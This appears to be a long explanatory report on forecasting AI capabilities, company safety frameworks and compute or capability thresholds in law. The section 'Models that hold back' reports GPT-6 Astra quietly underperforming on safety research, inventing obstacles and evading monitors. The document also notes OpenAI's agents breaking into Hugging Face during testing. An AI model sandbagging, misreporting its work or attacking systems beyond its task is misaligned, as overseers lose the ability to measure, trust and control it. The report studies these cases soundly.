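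People can also be surprised by something they predicted. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Clark why so many people outside the industry were "still in a fog". Clark answered that he had "consistently underestimated AI progress" too. For example, he said, Anthropic's staff were surprised when Claude was writing much of the company's code, even though internal documents from the previous year had predicted it for about that time. If the Mythos shock was partly like this, it is weaker evidence of a failed forecast than it seems.

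Access to the finished Mythos model did not remove Anthropic's uncertainty. The recent slope of its capability index was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier slope, depending on which model Anthropic chose as the turning point. Most of its tests were too easy to measure Mythos's capabilities precisely. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue, although METR's October assessment suggests that the trend did continue.

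Staff also disagreed about how capable their own model was. Anthropic asked 18 of them whether Mythos could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it an even chance after three more months of work on the surrounding software. In the first weeks, some people reported that the model had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic checked, the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and in some cases the model had carried out a person's plan.

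### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in late 2025, explains the term. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do anything a person can do through a computer, and could work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

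Greenblatt turned the description into tests. Such a system should be able to automate practically all AI research, nearly all the remote scientific work of most individual companies or laboratories, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he will count the forecast as wrong. He gave the forecast about a 6% chance of being right.

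His main reason was that progress would have to be far faster than the trend. METR's data implied that by the end of 2026, models would succeed half the time on tasks that take people 16 hours, and 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks. Mythos Preview reached both figures in the spring, about eight months early.

Greenblatt's conclusion still looks better than the trend he based it on. He had worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 and found that, by September 2026, AI would have to complete most engineering tasks that take a company's own engineers many months. OpenAI's figures for October show its agents succeeding on only 35% of research tasks that take four to eight hours. Even his milestone for March 2026, success on most day-long tasks, was still some way off.

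Parts of Amodei's description have already come true. One of his examples was proving unsolved mathematical theorems, which AI did with Navier–Stokes. Someone who takes "powerful AI" to mean matching Nobel laureates at hard, well-defined problems could therefore call his forecast nearly right. Greenblatt's reading is closer to what Amodei wrote, and the forecast will probably be wrong on that reading.

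Amodei's dates have moved later. In January 2026, he put powerful AI perhaps two years away (Semafor, *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*). A month later, he gave it a 50% chance of arriving within one to three years and a 90% chance within ten (IANS, *AI may reshape global power before 2030*). In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for another "year or two", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

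Amodei said in February that the technology had developed about as he expected over the previous three years, give or take a year, according to RDCO's *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”* (2026). A one-year error matters little in a ten-year forecast, but it matters more in this forecast, which Anthropic made less than two years ahead.

### Other dated predictions

The blogger jessicata collects and grades AI predictions every year. The table shows five that leading companies or people at them made in 2025.

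| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong |
| Julian Schrittwieser (Anthropic) | Models will work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 | Right, judged by METR's 50% horizon |
| OpenAI | AI will make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 | Much too cautious |
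| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Artificial general intelligence will probably arrive during the current US presidential term | Open until January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | AI will invent major scientific hypotheses of its own in three to five years | Open until 2028 to 2030 |

Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025. jessicata judged the prediction false, though readers disagreed about whether Amodei meant lines of code or useful work. Even at Anthropic, the share was only somewhere above 80% in May 2026. According to Redwood Research, AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers kept in autumn 2025, but the engineers reported working only 20% to 40% faster.

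OpenAI's mistake is stronger evidence of how far developers can see, because the company had its own unreleased models and experiments to draw on and was forecasting barely a year ahead. It expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026, but that September its own agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

New results inside the companies also lead their leaders to change their forecasts. In autumn 2024, Hassabis said artificial general intelligence was perhaps ten years away. By January 2025, he was saying three to five. That same month, just after OpenAI announced o3's results in mathematics and science, Altman declared that the company knew how to build artificial general intelligence. Hassabis sets a demanding standard, a system that could have come up with relativity from what Einstein knew, so he and Altman may not have been forecasting the same event. Still,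 if one new type of model can halve a forecast, it was never very secure.

### Carlini's case for wide error bars

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, argued for this kind of uncertainty in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), a week before he joined Anthropic. He wrote that he would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most or all economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they became cheaper and somewhat better over five years without changing the world order. He expected something in between, but thought it a mistake to rule out either.

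Carlini argued that nobody has found a law that limits what language models can do, in the way that physics rules out reaching the Moon with a taller tower or a better balloon. People have named things that models would never do, and models have since done many of them. Carlini made this mistake himself in about 2021, when he thought that a system trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

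Carlini bases his argument for a plateau on the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected bases on the Moon. The share then halved within about five years and never recovered, and exploration slowed. AI has also advanced through rapidly growing spending, so it could slow if investors lose patience, even while the science still works. Carlini believed that something would eventually stop exponential growth in capability, but he had "no earthly idea" what.

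He also said he would become more sceptical of rapid growth if nobody showed within a year or two how to train new models on the outputs of existing ones. Further disappointing models like GPT-4.5, or a loss of funding, would point to a plateau. Since then, training models on their own successful attempts has driven much of the progress, and spending has kept rising. The evidence favours his faster future for now. A plateau is still possible, because NASA's budget also looked healthy until shortly before it fell.

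Carlini attached no probabilities to the two extremes, which weakens his argument. A company would prepare differently for a 5% chance of superhuman AI within five years than for a 40% chance, and his error bars are compatible with both.

### Who gains from confidence and from doubt

Leaders of AI companies have financial reasons to sound confident. Investors are more likely to fund a data centre costing tens of billions of dollars if they believe extraordinary AI is close. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting in 2025 on a *Politico* interview with Clark, wrote that he tends to ignore such claims from companies "raising money and trying to influence US technical policy". He took Clark more seriously than most because of Clark's long-running newsletter on AI research.

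Warnings can also be good advertising, since calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is powerful. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* quotes a sceptic who called the Mythos announcement "a PR success". When Clark's new institute promised to study AI that builds itself, Axios called the launch "a positioning play". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sees a tension between Amodei's September 2026 call for slower progress and Anthropic's plans to sell shares, which the company carried out two months later.

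Claiming not to know can also be convenient for developers, because they can't be blamed for having no plan if nobody could have known what was coming. Altman's statement that "No one knows what happens next" did not commit OpenAI to any course of action.

These motives are real, but they don't make the statements false. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no shares to sell, found in its own tests that Mythos was a step up from earlier models. Company leaders' forecasts have also been more accurate than most, and only slightly too optimistic in Todd's ranking. jessicata found that most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, but acknowledges that people who publish striking short-term predictions are more likely to be enthusiasts. A company trying to impress investors would also have been unlikely to predict "very small discoveries" for a year in which it went on to solve Navier–Stokes.

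The suspicion is more useful as a reason to prefer statements that events can contradict. Redwood Research complains that Anthropic sometimes wrote "we expect" and sometimes "could", so readers can't tell whether it meant a 50% chance or a 25% one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September 2026, Amodei said powerful AI agents with harmful goals could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. He also gave no probability, so a year without such damage would not prove him wrong.

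### One year ahead and five

In a September 2026 interview, Altman said that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", but also that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*. He could sincerely mean both, because OpenAI had already shown its next model to selected customers, while nobody had designed the models of 2031 or even chosen the methods for training them.

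Knowing what the next model can do improves a five-year forecast only a little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an outsider's estimate of each year's growth in time horizons is typically off by a factor of 2, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the five-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. A developer that knew next year's model perfectly would still have four uncertain years to forecast. If it forecast those years no better than the outsider, it would typically be off by a factor of 2^√4, or 4.

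Private knowledge would be much more useful if growth were steady, because a developer could learn the rate from the first year and correct its whole five-year forecast before anyone else. But the rate at Anthropic changed with Mythos, and the company attributed the change to specific discoveries by its researchers. To predict the next such change, Anthropic would have to know what its researchers would discover next.

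## How do AI companies plan safety work for capabilities they cannot foresee?

Leading AI developers don't know when their models will become dangerous, so they promise to act when a model reaches a certain level of ability rather than on a set date. They set out these promises in *safety frameworks*, published policies that list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards each one calls for. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

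A river town works on the same principle if it agrees to raise its flood barrier when the water passes a mark on the bridge. The town can do this without knowing when the flood will come, but it must read the water level correctly and set the mark low enough to leave time to raise the barrier.

### From threshold to safeguard

A *capability threshold* is a defined level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists to develop a new weapon with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

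OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still treats as the foundation of its approach, sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model with High hacking ability could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical hacking ability could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI needs safeguards for such a model during development, and promises to halt development until it has specified them.

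Testers check whether a model has reached a threshold by trying to get as much out of it as a determined attacker could. They use versions that rarely refuse, give them good tools and allow plenty of compute. OpenAI treats even the best result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

Companies also need a safety margin, since a model could cross a threshold between two tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" to warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind can test more often or move the alert thresholds.

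Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use a model, monitoring, and protection against theft. Google DeepMind may choose the measures only when a model reaches a threshold, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit future models. Anthropic used to list the controls future models would need, but found this too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

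This flexibility is sensible when nobody knows what the models of 2031 will be like, but it makes the companies' promises harder for outsiders to check. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic complained that OpenAI never specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a similar criticism of Google DeepMind's reliance on internal judgement.

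### How often to test

Anthropic's October 2024 policy tied testing to effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing power. The company had to reassess its models after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in post-training. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, a fourfold rise takes:

months = 12 × ln 4 / ln G

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, G is 12 and a test is due every 6.7 months. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency sixfold, G is 30 and the interval falls to 4.9 months. Epoch AI's range for efficiency growth runs from 2 to 50 times a year, which gives intervals from 8 months down to about 3 when compute grows fourfold. A company could therefore plan its testing staff quite well even if it knew very little about how fast efficiency will grow.

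None of the three current frameworks uses such a trigger.

| Company | When it assesses its models | How it allows for a margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every three to six months, and when it releases a significantly more capable model | No fixed margin |
| OpenAI | Before any release that could plausibly reach a new threshold | Starts on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross |
| Google DeepMind | Before the first release of a new frontier model, and after a large enough improvement | Alert thresholds |

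Dropping the compute trigger was reasonable, because a count of FLOPs would have missed GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.5, and a company can only estimate effective compute by testing the model anyway. But tests linked to releases can come late if staff have already been using a model internally for months. Anthropic partly covers this case by promising to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

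### A year to build, weeks of warning

Anthropic's earlier policy also called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and the dangerous level. Suppose a model falls just short of the warning level, and the company tests again after effective compute has grown fourfold. A further 1.5-fold increase would then reach the dangerous level. That takes two months if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and about six weeks if it grows 30-fold. Guaranteeing a full year of warning would require a 48-fold buffer at the slower rate and a 120-fold buffer at the faster one.

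Anthropic could not reliably measure even a sixfold buffer, and it removed the figure from its policy in October 2024. In the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one subject were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence.

Many safeguards take longer to build than these warnings allow. The table shows how much time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) would grow while developers build them.

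| Time to build the safeguard | Horizons double every 7 months | Horizons double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |

If a company starts work today on a safeguard that takes 12 months to build, it must design it for models that can do tasks 3.3 to 8 times as long as today's models can. If it waits to start until a model crosses the threshold that requires the safeguard, it must either hold that model back for a year or release it without the safeguard. Companies that use thresholds therefore still need to forecast capabilities, but only about as far ahead as the safeguard takes to build, rather than five years.

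OpenAI had much less than a year to prepare for GPT-6 Astra. It released its first model with High hacking ability in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of tests it could no longer rule out Critical ability in Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical, and it released the model two days later. A safeguard that took 12 months to build, begun in February, would have been half finished by the 7 August announcement.

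OpenAI coped partly because it had been strengthening its safeguards with each release since February, and partly because it slowed down. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July, and it held back a large reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. OpenAI did not halt all development, but it took many of these steps before concluding that Astra was Critical. In 2025, it had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but it mentioned no new version in either announcement.

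Astra also scored 100% on one of the tests, ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. The test was too easy to show the limit of Astra's ability. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that were not publicly known. OpenAI also had experts assess Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and Astra produced complete attacks.

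### Close calls in biology

A model's hacking ability is comparatively easy to test, because a working attack proves the model can produce one. Nobody can safely test a biological weapon that way, so Anthropic relies on substitute tasks, such as designing RNA sequences, and on studies involving human experts.

During 2026, Anthropic found it harder to judge whether its models had reached the CB-2 threshold. In June, it placed Claude Mythos 5 below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

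Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 that month. It treated the model as having CB-1 abilities but gave it broader safeguards than its predecessor, Opus 5, according to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). These safeguards also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either.

Each of these judgements may be right, but none shows how far the next model will advance. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because developing a weapon takes many steps and only a few of them may be holding a model back. A modest improvement on each step could make the model far more likely to succeed at all of them, as with writing a ten-digit number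 correctly.

The tests are also slow to run and replace. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic depended on tests that require a lot of human work. MCNAIR knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026.

Anthropic has responded by building some of its safety margin into its safeguards. It deliberately launched Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, with almost all biology queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies made similar choices in 2025, when tests could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

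Broadly blocking biology requests protects the public even if the company has misjudged what the model can do, which makes it a good response to uncertainty. It also stops biologists from doing legitimate work, and it gives no protection if someone steals the model and removes the filters.

### When has AI taken over the research?

The threshold for automated research has been even harder to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached this threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz supported releasing that model but warned that Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

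Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold. A model now crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of progress. For example, if effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in one year, which is two years' growth in one. In July 2026, Anthropic added that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

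METR's October estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was 1.9, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's threshold of 2 falls well inside that range, although the two organizations don't use identical baselines. The best available measurement therefore can't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, so the company has to rely on judgement, with a great deal of money at stake.

### Models that hold back

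All these tests assume that the model is trying to succeed. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did not try to. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

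The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. Astra instead did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

Anyone who saw only the 10% would have underestimated Astra's ability by more than a third. OpenAI found the gap because it could present similar work in two ways. Testers can't easily do this for weapons, since a request to design a dangerous virus looks dangerous however they present it.

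Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had reported that Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. In the November cases, nobody had asked it to. Neither result shows that Astra hid a dangerous ability, and its hacking scores were high enough to make it OpenAI's first Critical model. But a model can fake a failure much more easily than a working attack. Tests can therefore prove more convincingly that a model has crossed a threshold than that it hasn't, and companies often need to prove that it hasn't before they can release it.

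OpenAI's framework allows the company to use a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability if it suspects the model is deliberately underperforming. For Astra's safety research, that might mean treating a score of 10% as 16%. Nobody knows how large the correction should be on a test that has no harmless version for comparison. Forecasts would also be less accurate if newer models deliberately underperformed more than older ones, because scores would then rise more slowly than ability.

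Other surprises come after release, as when researchers got models that preceded Mythos to find security flaws. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from unintended model behaviour from "very low" to "low" because newly disclosed incidents during cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so Astra may still attempt such attacks in real use.

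### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

If a safeguard takes a year to build and a company learns only a month ahead that it will need it, the company must either wait or go ahead without it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, which made the policy workable even if every forecast was wrong.

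Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations on its own. It argues that the public faces the combined risk from all developers, and that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

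Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases, both of which apply only to models that cross the automated-research threshold. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong protections and that its own are weaker. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

The condition about competitors will rarely be met if the race stays as close as it was when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. To know it was far enough ahead, Anthropic would also have to predict what its rivals' unreleased models can do, and it has trouble predicting this for its own models.

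Nolan concludes that the new policy leaves Anthropic significantly less constrained by its own rules. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety described Anthropic as "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the withdrawn promise as one of their reasons.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. A company that stopped for two years would probably fall far behind, but OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra for several weeks and still released what it called its most capable model. Anthropic could have kept a firm promise to wait for a few months, which would have been long enough to cover many of the gaps between a late warning and a finished safeguard. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, had not yet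 happened.

The other companies have exceptions too. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind may consider whether similar models are already available with few protections. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a joint pause, provided that several leading developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms.

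### Research for next year or for 2031

Companies also have to decide how much safety research to aim at the next model and how much at problems that may take years, and both look urgent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

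A slower safety project can be the better choice even when timelines are short. Suppose a six-month project would cut the risk of a disaster by 10%. Another would cut it by 30%, but would take until the end of 2028 and be useless if an intelligence explosion came first. Ege Erdil puts the chance of an explosion by then at about 20%, which gives the longer project an expected risk reduction of 24%. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Even at 50%, the expected reduction would be 15%, so both men should prefer the longer project.

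If there is a 50% chance that the research will apply to future models, the longer project is worth 12% to Erdil and 7.5% to Kokotajlo, who should now choose the quick project. Uncertainty about what kind of AI will exist can therefore matter as much as uncertainty about when it will arrive. For example, someone who had spent 2022 to 2025 on protections for models that answer immediately would have had to adapt them to models that reason at length and act as agents.

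AI could shorten the long projects by doing much of the research itself, which is a reason to start with work that makes AI trustworthy enough to help. Astra's hidden underperformance on safety tasks shows that developers can't yet assume AI is that trustworthy.

Some long-term projects depend less on how future models work. A company will need to protect its models from theft whether they reason in words or in some way nobody has invented yet. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched "moonshot" projects to find unconventional ways to defend its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers.

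## How can governments make policy when the next five years are unclear?

Governments have to plan for AI with less information than AI companies have, and they usually act more slowly. A company can change its safeguards within weeks, while major legislation typically takes years. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every four to seven months, a law that takes two years to pass will first apply to models that handle tasks 11 to 64 times as long as models could when drafting began.

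The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. The report's own evidence quickly became outdated. It covers research published before December 2025 and gives 2.5 hours as the length of the longest tasks on which models succeed half the time. It came out in February 2026, the same month as Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR measured 12 hours.

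A panel of 40 scientists reached a similar view in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), calling the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It arises partly because companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Most governments, even in rich countries, also lack the technical staff to keep up.

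The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and found that hardly anyone measures whether they work. Some users record only inputs, not results. The panel writes that most of the instruments governments need already exist. That may be true, but it is not very reassuring when there is so little evidence that they work. The panel's first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

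### Submarines and other long plans

Armed forces have to plan further ahead than almost anyone. Pruet and colleagues use the example of the American Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and deter attack because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, by 2040 researchers would have done work that would have taken a century at the old pace. Before the last of the twelve planned submarines first deployed, the science of finding it would already be fifty years ahead of the level planners had expected at its retirement.

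The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and Pruet's team found very few measurements of AI's effect on science. They contrast Microsoft's goal of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials research into 25 with a warning from Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor that AI might even slow science by making flawed theories more useful. Engineers would also have to build the new sensors and test them at sea, and AI might speed up that work much less. But assuming that science will continue at its historical pace is also a forecast, and Pruet and colleagues warn against treating it as the safe one.

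None of the national security leaders interviewed felt confident predicting this future. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, called the problem "massive uncertainty". Some people tell decision-makers that AI will end the human race, while others say it can't add four-digit numbers.

This uncertainty can itself be dangerous. Pruet and colleagues consider two rival countries, one of them permanently behind in AI. The weaker country has little reason to attack if AI improves gradually, but it has more reason to strike first if it expects a sudden jump to give its rival a decisive advantage. A country that believes it has time to respond is less likely to panic, so better forecasts could make war less likely.

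Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments track how much AI output of a given quality a country can produce and how quickly it could redirect its computing power in an emergency. These measures would be fairly easy to forecast, but they wouldn't show what the AI could do.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers can't reliably predict which AI models will have dangerous abilities, so they have often based rules on the amount of computation used to train a model, which can be measured. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs) to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOPs, and the main duties they impose on developers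 include publishing a safety framework.

These compute thresholds become outdated because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Bengio and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about 3 times a year, with a range from 2 to 6. The table shows how the compute needed for an ability that takes 10^25 FLOPs today would fall. The last column uses Grok 4's estimated cost of about $1 million per 10^24 FLOPs, so a run of 10^25 FLOPs costs about $10 million.

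| Efficiency gain per year | FLOPs needed after 3 years | FLOPs needed after 5 years | Cost of that run at Grok 4's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 | about $300,000 |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^22 | about $40,000 |
| 6 times | 5 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 | about $1,300 |

Bengio and colleagues write that, at the upper end of current estimates, models could match today's abilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. That seems too low. If efficiency improved 6-fold a year, the upper estimate, the compute required would fall about 1,300-fold in four years. Even the central estimate of 3-fold a year would reduce it 81-fold. Their range fits annual improvements of about 2- to 3-fold.

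The bottom row of the table is probably too pessimistic for a different reason. Some of the most valuable methods save much less compute in small training runs than in large ones, so the savings may shrink as training runs get smaller. A developer would also need good data and many trial runs, which the table leaves out. But even the top row is within reach of a small company or a university department.

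Meanwhile, the most advanced models are using more compute. Training Grok 4 took 50 times the compute of the EU's threshold and 5 times that of the American ones. A legislature would have to raise its threshold four- or fivefold every year to cover only the most advanced models, but lower it by a factor of about three every year to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability. No fixed threshold can do both, so lawmakers first have to decide which models they want to cover.

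A training threshold also misses gains from inference compute and, as with GPT-5, from better post-training.

Compute is still useful as a first filter. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and a high threshold spares thousands of small companies from paperwork. Outsiders' estimates can be very rough, but the developer knows its own figure. ypyl's *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) describes such a design, in which models above a compute threshold would have to undergo outside testing. The tests would then determine whether a model was safe to release.

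A filter like this needs a way to catch exceptions. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new law. California requires a state department to review its definitions every year.

American lawmakers have also tried using company size to decide which developers to regulate. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a draft bill that covers developers that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. The later FRONTIER Act reserves its strictest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, according to amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Better algorithms don't make these thresholds obsolete, since a company that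 saves money on one model usually spends it on the next. But the thresholds would miss a small company that cheaply built something dangerous.

### Rules based on measured ability

The alternative is to regulate what a model can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for a law on frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. He proposed no specific thresholds, which a qualified agency would set. Under his proposal, regulators could block the training or use of a model that crossed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

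Such rules would work whether a dangerous ability arrived in 2027 or 2031. They resemble the companies' own safety frameworks, but a law would bind every frontier company, and someone other than the developer would judge the results.

They would also have the same problems as those frameworks. Biology tests are slow, and a model can deliberately do badly on tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's proposal for such a system gives far more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure abilities, where to set thresholds or who would carry out the assessments. Governments would have to work out most of that themselves. If nobody can make the measurements reliably, a law that depends on them would either never apply or apply whenever the regulator chose.

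David Sacks, who chairs the US President's council of science advisers, calls the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line for tests while China pulled ahead. He also calls it regulatory capture, meaning that big companies would get rules that protect them from competitors.

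Delays in approval are a serious worry. If time horizons at the frontier double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2.8 while a model waits six months for approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, private assessors with government licences would judge the largest developers. Amuse argues that if only a few firms qualified as assessors, the shortage could block a company as effectively as a ban.

The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against this bill because its heaviest duties fall on the largest companies. The bill also requires a yearly official check on whether there are enough assessors. Anthropic proposed another way to avoid the queue in a draft bill that leaked in September. Under that draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, with support from an independent evaluator, according to a statement quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand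 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Models would not have to wait for a licence, but the government would have to win in court to block a dangerous one before its release.

### Measures worth taking anyway

Some measures would be useful whether AI progress speeds up or stalls. IFP recommends 23 of them in case AI automates its own research. To qualify, a measure has to be cheap or useful even if that never happens. It must also target serious and irreversible harms without slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising careful companies and countries, or creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

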